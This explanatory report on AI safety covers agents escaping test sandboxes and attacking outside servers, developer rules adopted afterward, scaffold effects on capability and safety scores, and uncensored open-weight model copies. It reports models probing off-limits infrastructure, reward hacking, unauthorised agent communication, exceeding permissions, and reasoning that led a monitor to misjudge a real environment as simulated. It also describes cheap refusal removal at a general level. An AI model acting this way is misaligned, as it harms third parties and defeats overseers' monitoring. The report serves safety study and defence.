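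OpenAI similarly found that its own training sometimes rewarded agents for probing off-limits infrastructure, and that this behaviour became more common over a training run that contributed to its internal model. Turning off a classifier during a test in July didn't cause the behaviour.

The missing safeguards still matter, because a reckless model in a sealed sandbox can't reach anyone outside. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. Its Fable 5 classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Even when they scored only the models' actions, without the instructions, they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript.

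Misaligned behaviour can also weaken a safeguard that is running. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. When Anthropic hid only the reasoning from the monitor, the rate rose to about 50%. This result is a reason for caution about OpenAI's claim for its own chain-of-thought monitoring, although the two companies' monitors may work differently.

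Badly designed tasks contributed to the agents' misbehaviour in all three organisations' tests. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. AISI's prompt sometimes led agents to believe that they couldn't succeed within the rules, though some broke the rules even when they had the information they needed. An impossible task gives a persistent model a reason to keep searching after the permitted options run out, but it doesn't excuse an attack on a third party.

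Both companies' accounts include both explanations, missing safeguards and misalignment. OpenAI lists reward hacking, persistence, unauthorised communication and goals picked up from other agents, alongside safeguards that it had not extended to its tests. Anthropic describes a failure of operational security and two alignment failures. Missing safeguards best explain how the attacks reached outsiders, and misalignment best explains why the models attempted them. The distinction matters for the companies' customers, who use models with more safeguards, and for their staff, who may not.

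Newer models seem to behave better, but not well enough to rely on. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. The newer models also did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was fake.

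### The rules adopted since

Under the new rules, the filters stay off when a test requires it, but OpenAI adds protection around the model. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in Astra's class, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools. High-risk code must run in stronger sandboxes behind two separate layers of network isolation, with no direct or indirect route to the open internet.

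OpenAI now also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In July, agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face server to gaining administrator access across several clusters, so a pause after an hour could have prevented much of the damage. The rule also makes pausing the default when staff are unsure, whereas in June they let the test continue.

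Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The best practices that it asks outside testers to adopt, and follows itself, include these:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the tester checks this before every evaluation. Exceptions require work with Anthropic on whether the tester can detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds.
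- Before the evaluation, the tester asks the model to try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- The tester confirms that each task is solvable in principle.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed, and a monitor that knows these limits watches the run and ends it if the model breaks them.

Anthropic wants the limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open. If the model is falsely told that there is no internet, it has a reason to treat real systems as fake.

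However, instructions may become less effective during a long run. When Anthropic replayed Mythos 5's attack and inserted a reminder of the limits immediately before the next action, the model stopped 90% of the time. When three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the next action, it stopped only 40% of the time. The original run had nearly 1,900 actions. The replays didn't test whether a limit stated at the start would keep an attack from starting. It might, but a monitor is still necessary in case it doesn't.

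The rule about solvable tasks is hard to apply to the most difficult tests because, as METR notes, it isn't always easy to tell whether an attacker can exploit a given software flaw. A tester who removed every unsolved task would also remove the ones most likely to reveal a new ability. It helps if the model can safely give up. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for identifying a broken task and stopping, but the test software also has to let them stop, and the software used to test Opus 4.6 didn't.

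AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, which used to be routine in its cyber tests. It is also adding detailed network controls, live monitoring and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. These limits make the tests somewhat less realistic, since a real attacker could use the whole internet.

The developers and testers wrote these rules for themselves, and outsiders have seen little of how the rules work in practice. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents acting against users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for an initial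 eight weeks, and its employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

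## Agent software built around a model

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were language models running inside software that let them work on a computer for hours. Researchers call this kind of software a scaffold or a harness, and any customer of a hosted model can write or download one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the harness determines which tools a model can use and what carries over from one request to the next.

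A scaffold can improve a model's performance, and it can also change how often the model refuses or behaves safely. Either effect can increase the number of harmful tasks an agent completes, so the two are easy to confuse. They have different causes, and the evidence for improved performance is much stronger.

### The parts of a scaffold

Imagine the museum has to close for a week of repairs. The woman who runs its website asks an agent to move that week's 140 bookings and write to the visitors.

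A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it can't look up a booking. The scaffold gives it a list of tools, such as one that reads the booking system and one that sends email. When the model writes a request in the right format, the scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input.

The model works in a loop. It writes a plan, takes one step, and compares the result with what the plan needed. If 35 visitors want the next Saturday and only 20 places are free, that result goes back to the model, which changes the plan. In a chat window, the woman would have to try each step herself and tell the model what happened.

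Checking an agent's work matters more as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task about 36% of the time. If a check catches and repairs half of the mistakes, each step succeeds 97.5% of the time and the whole task about 60% of the time, with no improvement in the model itself.

The scaffold also manages memory. A model keeps nothing between requests, so the scaffold must resend the earlier steps each time, and the model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When the history gets too long, the scaffold can drop the oldest part, replace it with a summary, or let the model keep notes in a file. Without a reliable record of who has had an email, the agent will email some of the 140 visitors twice and miss others.

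Finally, a scaffold can divide the work among helper agents, which are often copies of the same model with different instructions. One might write to school groups while another checks the emails for errors. Each helper usually gets only the text for its own part. The helper that writes to a visitor may have her new date but not the note about her wheelchair, so it may offer her a day when the lift is out of service.

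### What a scaffold adds to a model's skill

An older result shows how large the effect can be. SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix real software problems. In 2025, Pimpale and colleagues reported that Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on it with little elicitation (effort to draw out a model's best performance) and 62.2% with a lot. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50%, only the higher score would have triggered them.

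Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, cites that contrast as one model on one test, and set out to measure the effect under controlled conditions. GAIA is a benchmark of 466 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace used 139 of them, 53 from the easiest of three levels and 86 from the middle one, and published the hypotheses before collecting data. Five models attempted every task three times in each of three scaffolds:

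- ReAct, a common design in which a single agent alternates between reasoning and acting.
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which one role divides up the task, another carries out the parts, and a third reviews progress and can ask for revisions.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a full plan without tools and then carries it out in a fresh session.

On the harder tasks, the best and worst scaffolds were 20 percentage points apart for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6 for GPT-5.5. These figures count crashed runs as wrong answers. A software fault crashed many runs of the two more structured scaffolds with Anthropic's models, and when Starace left those runs out, the gap grew to 22 points for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. The true gap for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points, because counting every crash as a failure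 is too harsh, but leaving the crashes out may remove some of the longer and harder runs.

With the crashed runs excluded, Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from structure on the harder tasks, though its gap on the easier ones was only 3 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, which seems plausible because a capable model might plan and check its work without prompting. Given the result on the harder tasks, a developer can't assume that the choice of scaffold will matter less for its next model.

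The structured scaffolds made fewer tool calls than ReAct but recovered from mistakes more often on the harder tasks, which is consistent with the calculation about checking for errors. They didn't necessarily cost more. Gemini with the planner-then-executor scaffold was the cheapest combination at both difficulty levels and the most accurate on the harder tasks.

The comparison has some weaknesses. ReAct used a web browser while the other two scaffolds used a search tool, so part of its deficit may come from the tools rather than the loop. Starace also turned off every model's reasoning mode, which most people would leave on for hard work. The difference between the best and worst scores can't be negative, so random variation would make even three equally good scaffolds appear to differ by a few points. GPT-5.5's gap of 6 points could be largely chance, but the gaps for Opus are harder to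 explain that way.

### GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% and at 100%

Changing the scaffold can make even more difference when the original discards something the model needs. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal, and the score compares the player's action count with a human baseline. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the test's standard harness and 100% in an adapted one.

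ARC Prize, which runs the test, describes both set-ups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness uses features that the developer designed for that model. For OpenAI's models, it preserves their hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

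| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The last figure comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that appears to list each model's best score. The choice of harness can change which model is ahead. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness but trails it slightly in the adapted one. By contrast, Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds across eight benchmarks, in which scores shifted but the models' ranking stayed stable.

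More reasoning didn't make up for the weaker harness. ARC Prize ran the earlier GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning. With reasoning turned off, it scored 96.7% in the adapted harness. Its best score in the standard harness, reached at maximum reasoning, was 34 points lower. The best adapted run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had noticed the problem about five weeks before ARC Prize published those results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead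 of dropping them, the score rose to 38.3% and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model deserved a higher score. But both settings are available to anyone who pays for the API, and OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT and Codex, so the higher score is closer to what customers get. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. That is a good reason to use the standard set-up for ranking models, but not for judging danger, since an attacker will choose whichever set-up works best. ARC Prize has published both kinds of score since September.

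The Next Web's headline goes too far in crediting the harness instead of the model. The adapted harness supplies no knowledge of the games, but lets the model use an ability it already had. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar settings, and although that was on a different set of games, much of the gap between 38.3% and 99.9% must come from the newer model.

### Why refusals can change too

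Better memory and checking affect how well an agent does a task. A scaffold might also affect whether the agent takes on the task at all, for two general reasons.

A model can only refuse what it can recognise as harmful from the text it is processing. When agent software gives a model one part of a larger job, the model may lack the information that would have led it to refuse the whole. It may then carry out its part even though its refusal training is intact.

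The other reason is that a refusal a model learned from training on conversations may not carry over to agent work, where most of the incoming text is output from tools and the response is an action. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training based on human feedback failed to prevent misaligned behaviour when a model moved from chat to agent tasks. It also cites a study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that longer chains of reasoning reduced safety across 13 models.

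Both explanations are plausible, but neither gives the size of the effect.

### What happened to safety scores inside scaffolds

Gringras tried to measure the effect of scaffolds by giving six models the same questions directly and inside three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored responses. The study first appeared in March 2026, and these figures come from its October revision.

Of the four benchmarks, one tests for social bias, one for belief in common falsehoods, and one for sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user seems to think. The fourth mixes requests a model should refuse with harmless ones that sound alarming. A "safe" answer means something different on each benchmark, so the combined score is only a rough index.

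The first scaffold was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. In the second, a copy of the model reviewed the first answer for unsafe, biased or false content, and the model could then revise it once. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, gave each part to a separate worker, and combined the workers' answers.

Direct questioning gave safe answers 75.9% of the time. ReAct gave 75.1% and the critic 75.0%, both within the 2 points that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as no practical difference. Map-reduce gave 68.6%, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The averages hide large differences between models, shown here in percentage points:

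| Model | Safe when asked directly | Change with ReAct | Change with critic | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

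Gemini's starting score isn't comparable with the others because it excludes the sycophancy benchmark, on which models did worst. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8.

The map-reduce result appears to come from how the software split up questions rather than from a failure of the models' safety training. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the software almost always dropped the answer options when it split up a question. Only the final step had both the options and the workers' answers, and it had to match one to the other. In a smaller experiment, Gringras gave every worker the whole question, and the scaffold made almost no difference, with 837 safe answers out of 1,100 on open-ended questions, compared with 843 for direct questioning.

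That experiment also compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions of the same questions. Changing the format moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, more than most scaffolds did. Without the options, scores rose from 94.3% to 99.2% on the bias questions and from 33.7% to 53.3% on the sycophancy questions. Some of the difference may come from the marking, since software extracted the multiple-choice answers while another AI model judged the open-ended ones. Across the main study, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.5%.

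However, format alone can't explain the map-reduce result. Removing the options raised scores when a model answered the whole question, but scores fell when workers answered parts of it. They probably fell because the workers' answers didn't contain what the final step needed. This defect in the scaffold would give users worse answers, but it doesn't mean that the model had become more willing to do harm.

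Scores on the benchmark closest to trained refusals improved under map-reduce, but this is less reassuring than it seems. The model should answer 375 of the benchmark's 500 requests and refuse only 125, so a model that never refused would score 75%. The improvement could therefore reflect fewer needless refusals, possibly alongside fewer necessary ones.

The study also provides little evidence about agents that take actions. The ReAct agents could not reach the internet or change anything, and they used a tool in only about a quarter of their runs. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, though the drop under map-reduce was still 5.6 points with that model excluded. The results are good evidence that running a model in a loop doesn't by itself make its answers less safe, but they don't show whether a model that declines to describe a harmful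 act would also decline to carry it out.

### When agents can act

Tests of agents with tools give worse results, and Gringras summarises several. On Agent-SafetyBench, a set of 2,000 test cases, none of 16 models behaved safely more than 60% of the time. In tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, agents behaved unsafely in 51% to 73% of the scenarios that gave them the opportunity. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that leading models were surprisingly willing to carry out openly malicious tasks as agents.

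These rates are alarming, but they don't isolate the effect of the scaffold. A model that fails half of a set of agent tests may also refuse poorly in conversation, and some of its failures may be mistakes rather than compliance with harmful requests. To isolate the scaffold's effect, a tester would have to give the same model the same harmful task in conversation and as an agent, then compare the results.

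A more recent test shows how much an agent's conduct depends on its model and not just on its access to tools. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement from September 2026, describes giving agents difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would exceed their permissions. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI's test with decoy targets gave a similar result. Both tests measure overstepping rather than obedience to harmful requests.

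### Do scaffolds bypass safeguards?

When a scaffold uses a hosted model, every request still passes through the developer's filters, and the refusal training is still in the model's weights. But the scaffold changes the share of tasks the agent attempts and the share of those it completes. The number of harmful tasks it finishes depends on the product of these two shares.

In an invented example, a model refuses 98% of harmful requests and succeeds at 40% of the ones it attempts, so it completes 8 out of 1,000. A scaffold that raises the success rate to 60% without changing the refusal rate brings that to 12. One that only lowers the refusal rate to 90% brings it to 40. A gain in skill matters less when refusals are strong, and it matters most for requests that the model has no reason to refuse, such as the question about the museum's booking form.

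Solid evidence supports such gains in skill, but not the claim that scaffolds generally weaken refusals. Some scaffolds add protection. The critic in Gringras's study raised the share of truthful answers from 83.5% to 87.6% and the share of answers free of sycophancy by 2.1 points, although losses on the other benchmarks outweighed these gains. Rosser and Foerster used an automated search to design scaffolds for safety and reported an improvement of 79.4%. In OpenAI's own tests, its production harness and system prompt cut attacks on surrounding infrastructure by as much as 100-fold.

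A protective scaffold only helps if the person running it wants the protection. When a developer supplies the scaffold as part of its product, a critic or an approval step can stop an honest user's agent from doing damage. Someone who intends harm and writes their own scaffold will leave those parts out. Their requests still pass through the developer's filters, which is a reason to keep safeguards against misuse on the developer's servers rather than in the agent software.

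Scaffolds bypass safeguards only in a limited way. They let users reach abilities that a chat window doesn't expose, and some arrangements prevent a refusal that would otherwise have occurred. They don't switch safeguards off, and the same scaffold can make one model safer and another less safe.

### Gains after release

A scaffold is also the easiest way to make an existing model more capable, since it requires no access to the weights. ARC Prize dates GPT-5.6's official ARC-AGI-3 score of 7.78% to 9 July 2026. OpenAI published its result with the two extra settings on 29 July. In those three weeks, the model's measured ability on the public games had roughly tripled without any change to the model.

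OpenAI knew its own product well, but outsiders make such improvements too. The makers of Devin, a coding agent, put GPT-6 Astra into their own harness on the day the model launched. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries across two competitions for the 2026 ARC Prize. No developer's safety team can try that many variations before a release. All the winning solutions are open source, so a technique that one team discovers is soon available to everyone.

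Some of these techniques are simple. In July, ARC Prize gave an interim award to Tufa Labs for a small open-source model that played the games by writing and running Python code. Fox and colleagues, who won the paper prize, gave a model a complete record of its observations and actions and let it search that record with code. Other techniques combine many small gains. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of actions and record in files which guesses were confirmed or rejected. The system scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, running an open model on a single graphics card for nine hours. Frieder found no single component responsible for the result. Retraining may also have contributed to the best entry in each competition, because one selected submission per track used weights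 that the team had trained further.

Models can now build parts of the scaffold themselves. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a sandbox for running code, the model wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route-finder, added combat rules, modelled the guards' patrols and then wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. A tester who supplies a few simple tools may therefore be measuring an agent that has many more.

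These gains have limits. A scaffold can't supply knowledge that a model lacks unless the scaffold can fetch it, and Starace's results for GPT-5.5 suggest that some models have little left to gain on some tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is also a favourable case for scaffolds, because its standard harness didn't provide memory that the models needed. A new scaffold should improve results less on a safety test that already uses a good one.

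Still, Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that improvements in models increasingly came from techniques applied after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it produces an answer. Developers do much of this before release, but customers can also buy more computing power and use it for longer runs or more helpers.

A finding that a model can carry out a dangerous task stays true whatever scaffolds are built later, but a finding that it can't holds only for the scaffolds, time and money that went into the test. For this reason, METR treats its own measurements as reasonable lower bounds. Starace notes that METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two of the models in one study, and less on the others. A criminal group with a specific target could spend longer and start from whatever scaffolds other people had published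 by then.

Testers therefore need to record the date of a negative result, describe the scaffold they used, and test again when better agent software appears, even if the model is the same. It also helps to record how far below the danger threshold the model scored. Results from GAIA and SWE-bench suggest that a margin of 10 points is little reassurance, because changing the scaffold alone can raise a score by more than that. If a new scaffold appears for a hosted model, the developer can at least tighten its filters or withdraw access while repeating the tests.

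## Modified copies of open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and change it, and many people republish the changed copy, called a derivative, under another name. The developer can't tighten the filters or withdraw access once people run the model on their own computers.

### What comes with the download

An open-weight release consists mainly of the weights and some small files that tell software how to run them. It doesn't include account checks, monitoring or bans. The developer can publish an input or output filter alongside the weights. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider such filters valuable but point out that anyone with the weights can easily turn them off.

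Suppose the security consultant from the museum example downloads an open-weight model. He writes the system prompt himself or leaves it empty. He might install a filter, especially if he is building a product for other people, but he can remove it whenever he wants. The remaining safeguard is the model's trained refusals, which he can remove by changing the weights.

The same model is often available both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. Moonshot, a Chinese AI lab, offers its model Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API, where it can apply any wrappers it chooses. People who download the weights can run the model without them.

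### Leaving out a filter, removing refusals and adding skills

People describe many kinds of altered model as "uncensored", but the changes behind that word differ in what they give the user.

Leaving out a filter lets requests that it would have blocked reach the model, which is unchanged and may still refuse them.

Removing refusals alters a model's weights so that it answers requests it already had the knowledge to answer but used to refuse. Unlike a jailbreak, which has to work on each new request, the change is permanent and passes to everyone who copies the modified weights. It is also cheap. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a model with 70 billion parameters (individual weights) for under $200. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, the head of an AI security company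 says that removing refusals once required a senior data scientist, and that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it.

A company can even weaken a model's safeguards by accident. If it trains the model further on harmless company documents, the model may refuse less often than before.

Adding a harmful skill is harder, because someone has to supply what the model never learned and check that the result works. Casper and colleagues cite research that identified variants of open-weight models trained specifically for malicious tasks.

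| Change | What it alters | What the user gains | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a filter | Nothing in the model | Answers that the filter would have blocked | Nothing |
| Removing refusals | The weights | Answers that the model could give but withheld | Little money or expertise |
| Adding a skill | The weights | Abilities that the original lacked | Suitable material and a way to check the results |

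### How many modified copies people publish

Hugging Face is the main site for sharing open-weight models. Sokhansanj searched its model names, tags and descriptions for words suggesting that someone had removed a model's restrictions. By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories, online folders that usually hold one model each. They belonged to 1,303 accounts and had about 43 million downloads.

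The modified models made up about 0.4% of the more than two million models on the site. One unmodified model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38 million downloads, nearly as many as all the modified models together.

The top five accounts supplied 60.6% of downloads, and one account, which appears to belong to a single person, hosted 1,593 of the repositories. The most common model size was about eight billion parameters, which takes up roughly 16 gigabytes and fits on a mid-range gaming graphics card. More than half of the repositories contained files in a format designed for ordinary computers.

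The number of models whose weights have been edited directly to stop refusals has grown especially fast. Michigan Public reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 of them, up from about 600 in 2024. New software that automates the editing probably contributed to the growth. The 6,000 can't be added to Sokhansanj's 8,608, because his search also covered these models.

### Why the counts don't measure harm

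The search can count the same model more than once. If someone publishes a modified model and three other people each upload a compressed version, the search counts four repositories. The search terms also included "roleplay", so some of the models may be intended for interactive fiction. On the other hand, the search misses modified models whose names and descriptions contain none of the search terms.

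Hugging Face's download counts don't show how many people use a model. A student who rented a new cloud computer every morning for a month and downloaded the same model each time would add 30 downloads. A criminal service that downloaded the model once and sold access to 500 customers would add only one. Hugging Face also had no download figures for 837 of the repositories.

Neither number measures how people use the models. Michigan Public's interviewees named legitimate uses, including cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Some people also object to refusals on principle. The developer of a program that removes refusals complained that "this very small set of entities", meaning the large AI companies, decides what is acceptable.

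Evidence of harmful use comes from other sources. Michigan Public describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack, but it calls the evidence on how people use such models anecdotal. The evidence is much stronger for image generators. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Sokhansanj's count leaves out image generators, so it misses the best-documented harm from modified models.

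The counts do establish that supply is plentiful. Someone who wants a language model without refusals doesn't need to know how to make one.

### How often the modified models comply

Sokhansanj tested whether models advertised as unrestricted really were by giving 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five originals. The originals complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and the modified models with 80.0%. On requests for harmful instructions, such as help with fraud, compliance rose from almost zero to over 75%.

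Size made no consistent difference to how often the modified models complied, and some with 14 billion parameters complied as often as ones with 70 billion. The modifications rarely broke the models, since only about 3% of their responses were errors or nonsense.

The 19.2% average depends heavily on one original that complied with 39% of the requests. The other four averaged about 14%. Only five originals were tested, so the comparison isn't a before-and-after test of the same 20 models. The 20 also weren't a random sample, because Sokhansanj chose them to cover the main model families, with a preference for large and recent models.

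"Unsafe" is a broad label here too, because some of the requests tested Chinese rules on social stability, which forbid things that are legal elsewhere. The test measured willingness to answer and counted partial answers as compliance. GPT-5 graded the responses, and its grades matched Sokhansanj's on 99.7% of a sample of 300. That is good evidence that the models complied, but not that their answers were correct.

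A counter-terrorism benchmark piloted in 2026 tested requests for more serious help. The pilot covered nearly 2,500 graded responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Two of the open-weight models were published copies modified to remove refusals, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The testers chose these two as a worst case, so the figures don't describe a typical modified copy.

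The pilot also found that many models would be useful to a terrorist without modification. About a third of all responses gave meaningful help beyond what a web search would provide. When the testers claimed to be researchers instead of stating a harmful purpose, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. The safest models included Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, which is open-weight.

Removing refusals therefore makes the most difference to a model that previously refused reliably. The pilot's figures are only approximate, because it covered just 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on its creators' list. Each test was also a single question, so a persistent user might get more out of the unmodified models than these figures suggest.

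### The safety gap

A model that agrees to everything is dangerous only if it knows something dangerous. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, combine the two conditions in one measure. They call a model's capacity to give accurate, actionable answers to harmful requests its effective dangerous capability, and estimate it as

*E* = *a* × *c*

where *a* is the model's accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge and *c* is the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is *E* without safeguards minus *E* with them.

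The researchers applied this measure to two model families, Qwen-2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama-3 from 1 to 405 billion. They removed the refusals in two ways, by brief further training and by editing the weights directly. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. After removal, compliance was as high as 95%.

Accuracy barely changed, so the safety training had hidden the models' knowledge without removing it. On the biology questions, accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest.

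The table uses those accuracies to show why the gap grows. For simplicity, both models are assumed to go from 5% to 95% compliance.

| Llama-3 model | Accuracy | *E* with safeguards | *E* without safeguards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

With their safeguards on, the larger and smaller models look almost equally harmless. A developer that tested them only this way could conclude that the larger model was no more dangerous than the smaller one, even though it knows far more and anyone can remove its refusals.

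The absolute values of *E* mean less than the comparison. The knowledge test has four options per question, so a model that guessed every answer would be right 25% of the time. If it also complied with 95% of requests, it would score 0.24. The test questions are also mostly harmless, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overestimate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones.

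The evidence for the largest model is weaker than for the others because the researchers had to use a compressed version of it and could remove its refusals in only one of the two ways. The gap widened with size in both families of models, but two families aren't enough to establish a general law.

The study weakened the reassuring argument that removing a model's refusals ruins the model. Removing them through further training made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with smaller losses in larger models. Removing them by editing the model directly had almost no effect on the quality of those answers.

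### Safeguards designed to resist tampering

The models in that study had ordinary safety training, which wasn't designed to survive deliberate modification. Researchers have since proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI, tested several of these methods as part of its evaluation of 21 open-weight models.

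The researchers subjected every model to nine kinds of tampering, including both malicious changes and harmless further training. For each combination of model and tampering, they tried 40 settings and reported the one that damaged the safeguards most. They scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

The researchers also required each modified model to keep at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without this requirement, the results can be misleading, because a model that agrees to every request may be too incompetent to help. When the researchers pursued the highest harm score without it, Qwen3-8B's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%.

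Even with the rule, at least one kind of tampering raised every model's harm score above 0.74. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached scores of 0.86 to 0.90.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The undefended version reached 0.88 in the worst case, and the best of the five reached 0.76. But before any tampering, the defended model's general score was about 18%, compared with about 45% for the original. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. A company would be unlikely to adopt a defence that made its model so much worse.

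Hossain and colleagues then ran their own tests of seven defences on three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. One defence did much better against a deliberately weakened attack after tuning, and cut Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07, so it might help against accidental damage or a low-effort attack. Against the stronger version of the same attack, both defences they tuned still let the harm score reach at least 0.82.

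The inventors of these defences have often reported better results than other researchers found. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, in which published defences were reported to withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training, but the best withstood several hundred when other researchers attacked them. One likely reason is that inventors test a defence against the attacks they have in mind, while attackers can keep changing the settings until something works.

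The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, a press release about the study, makes the 21 models sound more advanced than they were. None had more than eight billion parameters. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, or 350 times as many. The researchers also ran smaller experiments on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, which reached 0.86 and 0.93, so larger size gave no protection in that range. Other researchers have reported removing refusals from a model with a trillion parameters, but the results are less predictable at that scale and the model's performance can suffer.

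A model's size limits who can run it. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than any home computer has. But a company with enough hardware could run a modified copy and sell access to it. This was still rare among legitimate providers in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large service that gives customers access to AI models.

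Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. If so, the realistic goal for a tamper-resistant model is to make removing them so laborious that few people will bother. It would be more useful to know how much time, money and expertise the removal took than to have a single worst-case score, which doesn't show how close a defence comes to that goal.

### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of training

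Removing refusals reveals nothing that a model never learned, so filtering the training data is an obvious alternative for open-weight models.

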